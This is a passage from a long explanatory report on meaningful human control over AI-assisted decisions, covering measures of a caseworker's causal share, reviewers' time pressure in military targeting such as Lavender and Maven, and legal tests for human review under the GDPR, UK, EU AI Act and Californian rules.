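The clumsy caseworker has a larger share of the decision than the one who corrects all of the AI's mistakes, and the one who decides at random has the largest. This is because the model is built on the assumption that the combined system has no internal noise, so everything the AI's output does not explain counts as the person's contribution, including fatigue, slips and prejudice. For example, a caseworker's share rises if they refer more claimants with foreign names regardless of the AI's advice.

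The opposite problem affects the caseworker who checks everything and agrees with the AI. This caseworker would have paid the claim if an employer had admitted to a payroll error, so the decisions satisfy the tracking condition for meaningful control. But the share depends on the decisions people actually made, and on this day they all match the flags. The formula counts only the person's unique contribution, so it gives the caseworker no credit for reaching the same conclusions as the AI, even if the caseworker reached them before looking at the flags.

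Over time, the two caseworkers with shares of 0% should begin to differ, because the AI will eventually make a mistake and the careful one will correct it. If the office knows that some flags are wrong, a share that stays at zero for months is a serious warning, because it means nobody has rejected them. A share of 37% is much harder to interpret because, like an override rate, it does not show whether the disagreements were justified.

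For the same reason, the share would make a bad target. An office could raise it by buying a worse AI, setting an unsuitable cut-off or hiring people who ignore advice. None of these would give caseworkers more of the knowledge, time or authority that control requires. The share is more useful at the design stage, when a low predicted value can show an organisation that the person in the planned job would be able to change very little.

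Any such percentage is also easy to misread. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses how mathematicians should report their use of AI, advises against splitting credit by percentages because the number has no stable meaning unless one specifies what it measures. It adds that contributions can depend on one another. For example, a person may simplify a problem so that an AI can prove an intermediate result, which the person then uses to finish the proof. Similarly, a caseworker may discover an employer's mistake only because the AI's flag prompted a phone call. The formula counts rejecting that flag as a departure from the AI, even though the flag led to the rejection.

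### A causal share is not a share of the blame

Even a perfect measure of causal contribution would not show how much blame a person deserves. Beckers, who has proposed a formal definition of moral responsibility for AI systems, notes that philosophers usually require an epistemic condition as well as a causal one: the person should have been aware, in some form, of the action's possible moral consequences. The entropy formula does not measure awareness. Two caseworkers who refer every claim the AI flags and no others both have a share of 0%, even if one has good reason to trust the AI and the other knows that it often flags honest people's claims.

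Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs, however, argue in *Graded Causation and Moral Responsibility* that moral responsibility is proportionate to causal contribution. They think this contribution should reflect how close an action came to being sufficient for the outcome, not how close it came to being necessary. This view probably doesn't excuse the caseworker with a share of 0%. In the benefits office, clicking "refer" is enough to send a claim to the investigators whatever the AI advised, so the caseworker's contribution to each referral seems large.

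The AI's contribution to a decision also need not reduce the person's blame, although the word "share" suggests a fixed total divided between them. If two managers must both approve a referral, and both know that the claimant is honest, sharing the approval does not halve either manager's blame. A low human share also does not mean that the software deserves the rest of the blame, because the formula leaves out the managers who chose the software and set its cut-off.

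Douer and Meyer present the model as an initial step that measures only causal responsibility. They argue that it could inform legal decisions by exposing cases in which an organisation holds a person responsible for outcomes that the person hardly influenced. This use is reasonable if the person's share of causal responsibility prompts an investigation into what they knew and could do, but automatically excusing people with a low share would reward caseworkers who never open a file.

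The share is also an average over many decisions, so it does not measure how much someone contributed to one wrongful referral. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) provides separate measures for single events.

### The assumption that nothing changes

The model assumes that the combined system of person and AI is stationary, meaning that the relevant probabilities stay the same throughout the period. It also assumes that a long enough record would reveal those probabilities. Neither assumption holds if the office replaces the AI, fraud becomes more common or the caseworker learns to distrust certain flags.

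Suppose a caseworker follows every flag in January, loses faith in the AI, and refers a fifth of claims at random in February. The human's share of the decision is 0% in January and 100% in February. If the office pools an equal number of claims from each month, the formula gives 79%, which is neither month's share nor the average of the two. A manager who saw only the pooled figure would miss that there was no human check in January and that the AI's advice had no effect in February.

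Douer and Meyer recommend calculating the share repeatedly to see whether it settles, or calculating it only for a stable period. Saad and Meyer have since proposed a model for decisions in which conditions change over time (*Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, 2023). Recalculation can show that a caseworker's share has changed but not why. A rise could mean that the caseworker has become more careful, more tired or more suspicious, or that the AI has become worse.

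The original model also leaves out time. It predicts the same share for a caseworker who has ten minutes per flagged claim as for one who has 30 seconds, if both are equally good at telling fraud from honest mistakes. In practice, the second would probably rely more on the flag. Douer and Meyer say that future versions should include the time a decision takes and its effect on how much people rely on the AI.

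## What happens to control when AI sets the pace of military decisions?

Military operators are often short of time, and armed forces value AI largely for its speed. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that this speed can make human control a formality even when a person approves every strike. They therefore call for meaningful human control of decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons.

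They describe two ways in which people run short of time. Scarcity is inherent when events set the deadline, as they do once a missile is in the air. It is induced when people set the deadline themselves, for example when commanders expect reviewers to keep up with the software. A benefits office would also induce scarcity if the manager doubled the daily load to 200 claims, leaving the caseworker two and a quarter minutes for each, although no claim had become more urgent. An organisation can relieve induced scarcity by adding reviewers or accepting fewer cases, but it cannot delay a deadline set by a missile's flight.

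### Nuclear early warning

A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. In that time, officers have to detect the launch and decide whether the warning is real, and a national leader has to choose a response. The major nuclear powers broadly agree that a human must make that choice, but they have not ruled out AI for detecting launches. Supporters expect it to process sensor data faster and with fewer errors, which would leave the leader more time to think.

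Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI in nuclear early warning would give people more time to decide, for three reasons. Tests can show how accurate a system is on average, but not whether a particular alarm is right. Machine-learning systems also make some mistakes that no person would, as researchers have found by deliberately altering their inputs. And because the systems are opaque, working out why one has raised an alarm takes time. Since a false alarm could start a nuclear war, people have to check every alarm, which may use up the time the AI saved.

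People would need to check the alarms of even an extremely accurate system. Suppose a system examines the sensor data once a minute and raises one false alarm every ten years, which makes it right more than 99.9999% of the time. If a real attack came once a century and the system never missed one, ten out of every eleven alarms would still be false.

Whether checking the AI's output cancels the time it saves depends on how long each step takes. Suppose officers need eight minutes to interpret the data themselves and the AI needs one. The leader gains two minutes if officers can verify the AI's alarm in five, but loses two if verification takes nine. Amoroso and colleagues give no real timings, so they show only that checking could cancel the gain. Officers also have to verify warnings that don't come from AI, so only the additional checking counts against the AI.

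That additional checking could be quick if officers can compare the alarm with a radar the AI does not use. It could take very long if the AI has found a faint pattern, spread across many sensors, that no person could have found unaided. A system that finds such patterns offers the most new information but is also the hardest to check in half an hour.

### Gospel and Lavender

Amoroso and colleagues illustrate induced scarcity with Israel's use of AI in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They rely on two investigations, based mainly on anonymous sources in Israeli intelligence and the military, by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call. The first covered Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and the second covered Lavender, which marks individuals as suspected militants.

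The best-known figure, a rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, is for Gospel. Amoroso and colleagues attribute it to undisclosed sources, but Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, had made the same comparison publicly in a 2023 interview with the news site Ynet. If the military kept up that pace for a year, it would produce 730 times as many targets as before. An anonymous source compared the work to a factory, saying that staff had no time to examine a target in depth and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated.

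The other two figures are about Lavender. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Sources also said the system was wrong in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people who had only a loose connection to a militant group, or none.

The Israeli military rejected this account in April 2024, telling the Guardian that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The accounts conflict about what Lavender is, but they conflict only partly about how people used it, because staff can rush a check that the rules require. Records of how long reviewers took and how many names they rejected would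 be far better evidence than either account.

If the allegations about Lavender are accurate, the check was almost useless. At 20 seconds each, a reviewer could get through 180 names in an hour, about 18 of them wrong. Confirming that the target was male would reveal when the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not when it had marked a man with no link to a militant group, which was the most important error. Because the decision would not respond to whether the man had such a link, it would fail the tracking condition. The 20 seconds cannot be combined with the 100 targets a day, because these figures describe different systems and different kinds of target.

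Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice breaches the duty to take precautions in attack, and that anyone who knowingly tolerates a 10% error rate accepts the "virtual certainty" of attacking people who are not lawful targets. This conclusion depends on the allegations being true. A 10% error rate in recommendations also does not mean that 10% of attacks were wrong, because reviewers may have rejected some of the bad recommendations and the military may never have acted on others. But an armed force that knows about such an error rate would struggle to defend a check that cannot detect most of the errors.

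The allegations also cast doubt on whether AI itself sets the pace. Gospel could produce 100 targets a day, but according to the source, superiors rewarded people for approving them. Amoroso and colleagues think this pressure makes automation bias worse, because subordinates copy their superiors' lenient habits. They also point to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls "what you see is all there is", the tendency to build a story from the information at hand and neglect what is missing. A reviewer can see the list of targets immediately but may need hours to find the evidence that would remove a name from it.

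### The case for speed

Commanders have reason to want faster decisions, because an enemy may move or fire a missile launcher while analysts are still comparing reports. Modern sensors also collect more data than any staff can read. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Armed forces also fear that an opponent with faster systems will leave them only seconds to respond, so each side has a reason to speed up in case the other does.

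Supporters also hope that AI will reduce mistakes. People under pressure make terrible ones without it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. Software that sorted the information more clearly might help such a crew, provided it did not also increase the number of decisions they had to make.

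There is little public evidence so far that AI has reduced targeting errors. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) used records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, to examine US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when the military reportedly introduced image-recognition software there under Project Maven. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before that date, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after.

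Most of that increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike, but they may have nothing to do with AI. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, where commanders no longer needed near certainty that a strike would spare civilians. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. The figures therefore cannot show that Maven caused harm, and they don't support the claim that it prevented any.

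Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that merely copies existing military tasks can make that error happen faster. Lewis cares less about whether a human or a machine decides than about whether anyone assesses the results, because without that assessment an armed force cannot tell if its tools are helping. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

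### Maven in the Iran war

Project Maven's successor, the Maven Smart System, is a command and intelligence platform running software from the American company Palantir. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces used it when they attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review the intelligence, and that meaningful human control over what they struck became increasingly difficult.

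A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that isn't the time spent on each, because many people can review targets at once and planners may have chosen some of them months earlier. Giving every target a separate half-hour review that day would take 500 hours of work, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts. For an armed force the size of America's, assigning that many people is more a matter of priorities than of capacity. Software that prepares a target list in minutes instead of hours frees time that commanders can spend on checking or on more targets.

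Speed also has limited value once the obvious targets are gone. According to sources O'Connor cites, Cooper had told the White House by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the war went on. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). In September the mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for the strike and that the strike was a war crime (AsiaOne, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The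 mission also rejected the possibility that missiles meant for a neighbouring military site had hit the school by accident (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*).

The US government has not formally accepted blame. According to Shalev, Cooper acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. But when reporters asked Trump about it that summer, he replied, "I don't think it was us" (Iron Mountain Daily News, 2026).

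The Pentagon had not published its findings as of 26 November, O'Connor found. In March it began a formal command investigation, which can become the basis for disciplinary action (Al-Monitor, 2026). Members of Congress say that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, Egypt Independent reports. They demanded its release in July, and one asked again in October.

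Information about the role of AI comes from press reports that rely mostly on anonymous officials. In March, a source told Reuters (2026) that the people who prepared the targeting packages appeared to have used out-of-date information. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI or other data tools were to blame.

The most detailed allegations come from a Bloomberg investigation, which EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven then recommended the site as a target, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions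 about the specialists' role. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven also reportedly used Anthropic's language model, Claude. The New York Times reported that Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

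This evidence does not show that AI caused the strike. If the records were wrong, analysts working by hand could have put the school on the list too. To show that AI made the difference, investigators would have to find that people would have caught the error without Maven because they had more time, studied the site more closely or trusted the recommendation less. The public does not know who approved the target, what that person saw or how long they took.

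David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but that is weak evidence of control. If Bloomberg's sources are correct, a reviewer who compared Maven's recommendation with the military's own records would have found that the two agreed, because both relied on the same outdated label. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to check an independent source. Reuters found one such source, archived copies of the school's official website.

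### What control of military decision support would require

Amoroso and colleagues start from a 2021 position of the Red Cross on autonomous weapons. Under that position, people must be able to judge whether a weapon's operation is confined to lawful targets and to intervene if it is not, which presupposes limits on how long, how widely and on what scale they use it. For decision support, Amoroso and colleagues write a parallel requirement. Decision-makers must be in a position to:

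- assess whether what the AI reports is true;
- form a considered and well-informed judgement of its recommendations;
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on them;
- filter out the information and advice that they should not use.

They propose three ways to achieve this. Designers should slow the process at high-stakes decisions, warn users when over-reliance is likely and avoid overloading them. Armed forces should define who is responsible for what along the chain of command. Training should teach scepticism as well as procedure, partly because marketing exaggerates what AI can do and partly because people may accept its advice only when it confirms their stereotypes.

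Slowing the process works better when the scarcity of time is induced than when it is inherent. A ten-minute pause before bombing a fixed building may have very little effect on the operation, but in nuclear early warning it would use up a third of the time available. When time is inherently scarce, people must exercise more of their control beforehand, by deciding which sensors must agree and what officers may do if they cannot verify an alarm.

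The new requirement also omits the limits on scale that the Red Cross wanted for weapons, although these would do the most to address induced scarcity. Without a limit, commanders can respond to every improvement in the interface by asking for more targets. A force could base its limit on how many targets its staff can properly check. If ten reviewers each work eight hours and a proper check takes 30 minutes, they can approve at most 160 targets a day, however many the software recommends. Deciding how long a check should take would be the hard part, since a known ammunition depot needs less scrutiny than a house. But once a force has a written limit, anyone who exceeds it has to explain why. A limit would also address one of Article 36's original concerns, that people should consider the circumstances of each attack.

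### US policy and the UN talks

The main US policy on human judgement, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, does not set such a limit. Its January 2023 version requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying what level is appropriate. The directive covers weapon systems, including those that point out possible targets to an operator, but not planning software as such. Maven recommends targets and does not fire weapons, so the directive does not specify how long or how carefully people must review its recommendations. The law of war still applies to any attack they approve.

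Recent policy has favoured speed. In January 2026, a month before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy. But witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

International rules are further off. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Before their review conference in November 2026, Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed that they negotiate a treaty and complete a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). More than 100 states wanted a new law. But the conference agreed only "to elaborate by consensus"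 an instrument that may not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the talks will continue until 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both Russia and the United States.

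A binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover decision-support systems such as Gospel, Lavender and Maven, because, as their users describe them, they only pass recommendations to a person. A state could even comply with a ban on autonomous weapons by adding a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target. Amoroso and colleagues therefore want a broader treaty on military AI, based on a requirement for meaningful human control. They recognise that relations between the major powers make this unlikely soon, and suggest that states meanwhile write the requirement into their own military manuals, which doesn't take a consensus of 128 countries.

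## What does the law require of the person who signs off?

Civilian law already regulates human involvement in decisions about loans, jobs and benefits, while diplomats may need years to agree on rules for military decision support. Nearly all of these civilian rules place duties on the organisation rather than the person who signs off. They set out what that person must know and be free to do, and what the organisation owes the people affected if the reviewer's work is inadequate.

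### How a reviewer changes which rules apply

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

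Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It applies if the fraud software in a benefits office stops a payment by itself, but not if a caseworker considers the claim and then stops the payment, even if the caseworker looked at the claim only because the software flagged it. In that case, the claimant can still appeal under benefits law but loses the specific protections of Article 22. The law firm Pinsent Masons, discussing similar British provisions, explains that many organisations therefore configure AI to produce recommendations and leave the final decision to a human.

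*Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), a draft guide from the Dutch data protection authority, quotes European guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The involvement has to be meaningful, but the guide acknowledges that nobody has fully defined what that means and that there are few court rulings on it.

The most important of those rulings came from the EU's Court of Justice in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank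 "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either of them, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would have had no duty under Article 22.

The Court did not specify how strong the influence has to be. In the SCHUFA case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. A benefits office that buys its scores from a supplier and stops payment on nearly every high-scoring claim would be in a similar position. But a high rate of agreement alone should not prove strong influence, because a careful caseworker may also agree with every flag. A court would need evidence of how the caseworker reached the decisions.

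### The UK's new test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can also make regulations specifying which cases count as meaningful human involvement.

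The consequences of failing the test have also changed. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A British organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

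An EU employer whose reviewers only click "accept" may therefore be breaking a prohibition, whereas a British employer in the same position may only need to add four safeguards. This gives the British employer less reason to pretend that a human decided. But neither system gives these safeguards to someone whose case a human has meaningfully reviewed, even if the AI strongly influenced the outcome. Leaving them out makes sense only if the review protects the person at least as well as the safeguards would.

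The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A caseworker who refers 20 flagged claims without reading them would pass this test, because it requires only that the opportunity exists.

For everyone else, the main guide to the new law is draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The draft, which includes *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), is dated 31 March 2026, and the ICO consulted on it until 29 May. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice. The guidance was still a draft in June, so organisations should check for a final version before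 relying on its details.

Many employers misjudge whether their hiring decisions are solely automated, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment. Most employers regarded their software as decision support because a manager looked at the scores and selected the candidates, but the evidence suggested that managers often gave low-scoring candidates little or no attention. In one case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager studies the green ones, reviews some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button for each one.

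Whether a decision counts as automated can therefore vary from person to person within a single process. The successful candidate gets a human decision, while the rejected one gets an automated decision and should receive the safeguards. A benefits office could have the same problem if a caseworker phones employers about the first ten flags and refers the last ten without reading them.

### What a reviewer must know, do and be free to do

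The draft guides from the ICO and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens overlap considerably. Together they expect a reviewer to:

- understand roughly how the system reaches its results, which data it uses, where it fails and how often;
- have the skills needed to make the decision itself;
- review each case before the decision takes effect, while the outcome can still change;
- consider all the relevant facts, including any that the system does not have;
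- be able to justify accepting or rejecting the system's output;
- have the authority to change the outcome, enough time to use it and no fear of punishment for disagreeing.

The ICO wants human involvement in every decision. If a manager checks five claims out of 100 and the software decides the rest, 95 decisions have no human involvement, however thorough the five checks are. People who helped design the system do not count as involved, because they finished their work long before the particular decision. This is stricter than the philosophical tracing condition, which a designer or manager could satisfy for the whole office.

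The Dutch guide says that human involvement is less meaningful when the reviewer has less time, but that no single amount of time suits every decision. It warns against daily quotas. It also notes that one person may not be able to master both the subject and the software, as in some medical decisions, and suggests that a team could share the review.

People can have the authority to correct a system and still rarely use it. The Dutch guide describes Polish employment offices where staff could correct an algorithm's profiles of jobseekers but rarely did. Staff learned from a handbook that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check. The ICO advises keeping a record of how a human was involved, but recording only disagreements makes agreement the safer choice for staff. An office could reduce this pressure by asking caseworkers for a short reason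 whether they accept or reject a flag.

The UK Parliament's human rights committee also wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output, according to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026). Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's standard is hard to meet when the reviewer sees a red flag before opening the file. The Dutch guide suggests sometimes having reviewers decide before they see the output.

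The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, also called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The government had two months to respond but made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The committee's standard therefore remains a recommendation.

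These requirements all concern the conditions in which a reviewer works. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, also considers results, defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. A reviewer could meet every requirement above and still fail this test by introducing more errors than they corrected, as the used-car buyers did in Mishra and colleagues' experiment. An organisation can check reviewers' authority and training from its own documents, but it has to compare outcomes with and without reviewers to find out whether they improve decisions.

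### The fine on Uber

The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions about people. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and reached the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. The software temporarily deactivated accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when ratings fell too low, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Possible fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Drivers earned nothing from Uber while they were locked out. The Dutch data protection authority also found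 that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automatic decisions.

*Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, reports that the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions, so it did not have to judge whether a reviewer had enough time or training. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human being should have looked at the decisions first.

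Uber disputes part of this. According to Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company replied that its policies include human reviews and let drivers challenge a suspension. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

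The right to challenge a temporary suspension is a weak defence, because the software has already cut off the driver's income by the time the driver complains. Under Article 22, later human intervention is a safeguard for automated decisions that the law permits, and it does not make them human decisions. Uber's claim about permanent deactivations is a stronger defence if true, and records made before each deactivation could show whether a person had reviewed it.

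The figure of 126 drivers covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it leaves out drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. But the size of the fine depends heavily on the company's size. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) calculates that the fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025; the legal maximum is 4%. Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board summarised the case in October.

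The fine will not settle how good a human review has to be, even if it survives the appeal. If Uber had paid someone to click "deactivate" on every account the software flagged, the authority would have had to decide whether that person's involvement was meaningful. The law may also change. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed.

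### Human oversight as a duty in the EU's AI Act

Article 22 does not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many that only advise. High-risk systems include those used to select job applicants, score people's credit or assess who is eligible for public benefits. The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions, but not those that profile people. Having a caseworker make the final decision would not by itself release a benefits office from its duties.

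Article 14 applies to the companies that build these systems. They must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
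- stop the system safely.

The law rarely requires a second judgement. It does for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, awareness of automation bias may not help much, because planted errors misled even the doctors with AI training in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

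Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also monitor the systems, keep the logs they control for at least six months and, for uses such as recruitment and benefits, tell people when a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. This last duty fills part of the gap left by Article 22, because it covers a claimant whose case a caseworker has decided with the AI's help.

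None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until they apply, data protection law remains the main source of binding EU rules on what a civilian reviewer must do.

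### California's shorter definition

California uses the same legal mechanism as Article 22 but defines it more precisely. The state's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 for businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. Businesses already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules do not apply if there is human involvement, which requires the person who decides to do or have three things:

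- know how to interpret and use the software's output;
- review and analyse that output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A manager who sees only names and scores would probably fail the second requirement if CVs and interview notes were also relevant. The definition is clearer than the single word "meaningful" in the British statute, but it does not specify how long the analysis should take, whether the person must know the software's error rate, or what records the business must keep. It also applies only to businesses, so it does not cover a public benefits office.

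Some American laws require even less. The Social Science Research Council's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* cites two 2025 state laws as prime examples of the most minimal form of human-in-the-loop legislation. Virginia's law forbids AI to make critical criminal justice decisions without some human involvement. Kentucky's makes human review depend on the risk or the type of use.

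### The duty to inquire

A reviewer with time, training and authority can still rely on a tool that nobody has properly tested. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that English public law already addresses this problem through the duty to inquire. The duty applies to public authorities regardless of data protection law's rules on meaningful involvement.

It takes its name from a case about schools in Tameside, reported in 1977. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, and abandon a plan to replace them. The education secretary ordered it to carry out the plan, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate with selection and he doubted that the council could select the pupils in time. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and had taken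 reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary had not informed himself adequately, because he knew about the threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the suitability and reliability of the system as well as the facts of the case. The extent of that inquiry should depend on the statute and on how much weight officials give the AI's output. Besides knowing that a claim scored 74, the benefits office should find out what the score measures, how often high scores are wrong and whether anyone has tested the model on claimants with irregular work.

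The duty is hard to breach, however, because a court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The choice of what to investigate is mainly the authority's, and it does not have to make an inquiry merely because doing so would have been sensible. Huq cites the legal scholar Paul Craig, who doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more officials rely on a system, the more important information about it becomes to a rational decision.

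Huq's answer is persuasive in extreme cases. An office that refers every flagged claim without knowing the model's error rate has arguably failed to obtain the one fact that could justify those referrals. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of key inputs. But an office that has read the supplier's test report would probably satisfy a court, even if a test on its own claimants would have been much more informative. The duty is therefore more useful for identifying authorities that made no inquiries than for improving inquiries that were poor.

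The 2020 *Bridges* case is a close precedent, although it relied on the duty of public bodies to consider equality, not on *Tameside*. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court expected the force to investigate the software itself, even though officers reviewed the matches.

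### How the tests compare

The table compares the main written tests for reviewers. The Dutch and British columns show draft guidance, and the AI Act column shows duties that do not yet apply.

| Test | Dutch guide | British guidance | EU AI Act | California rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
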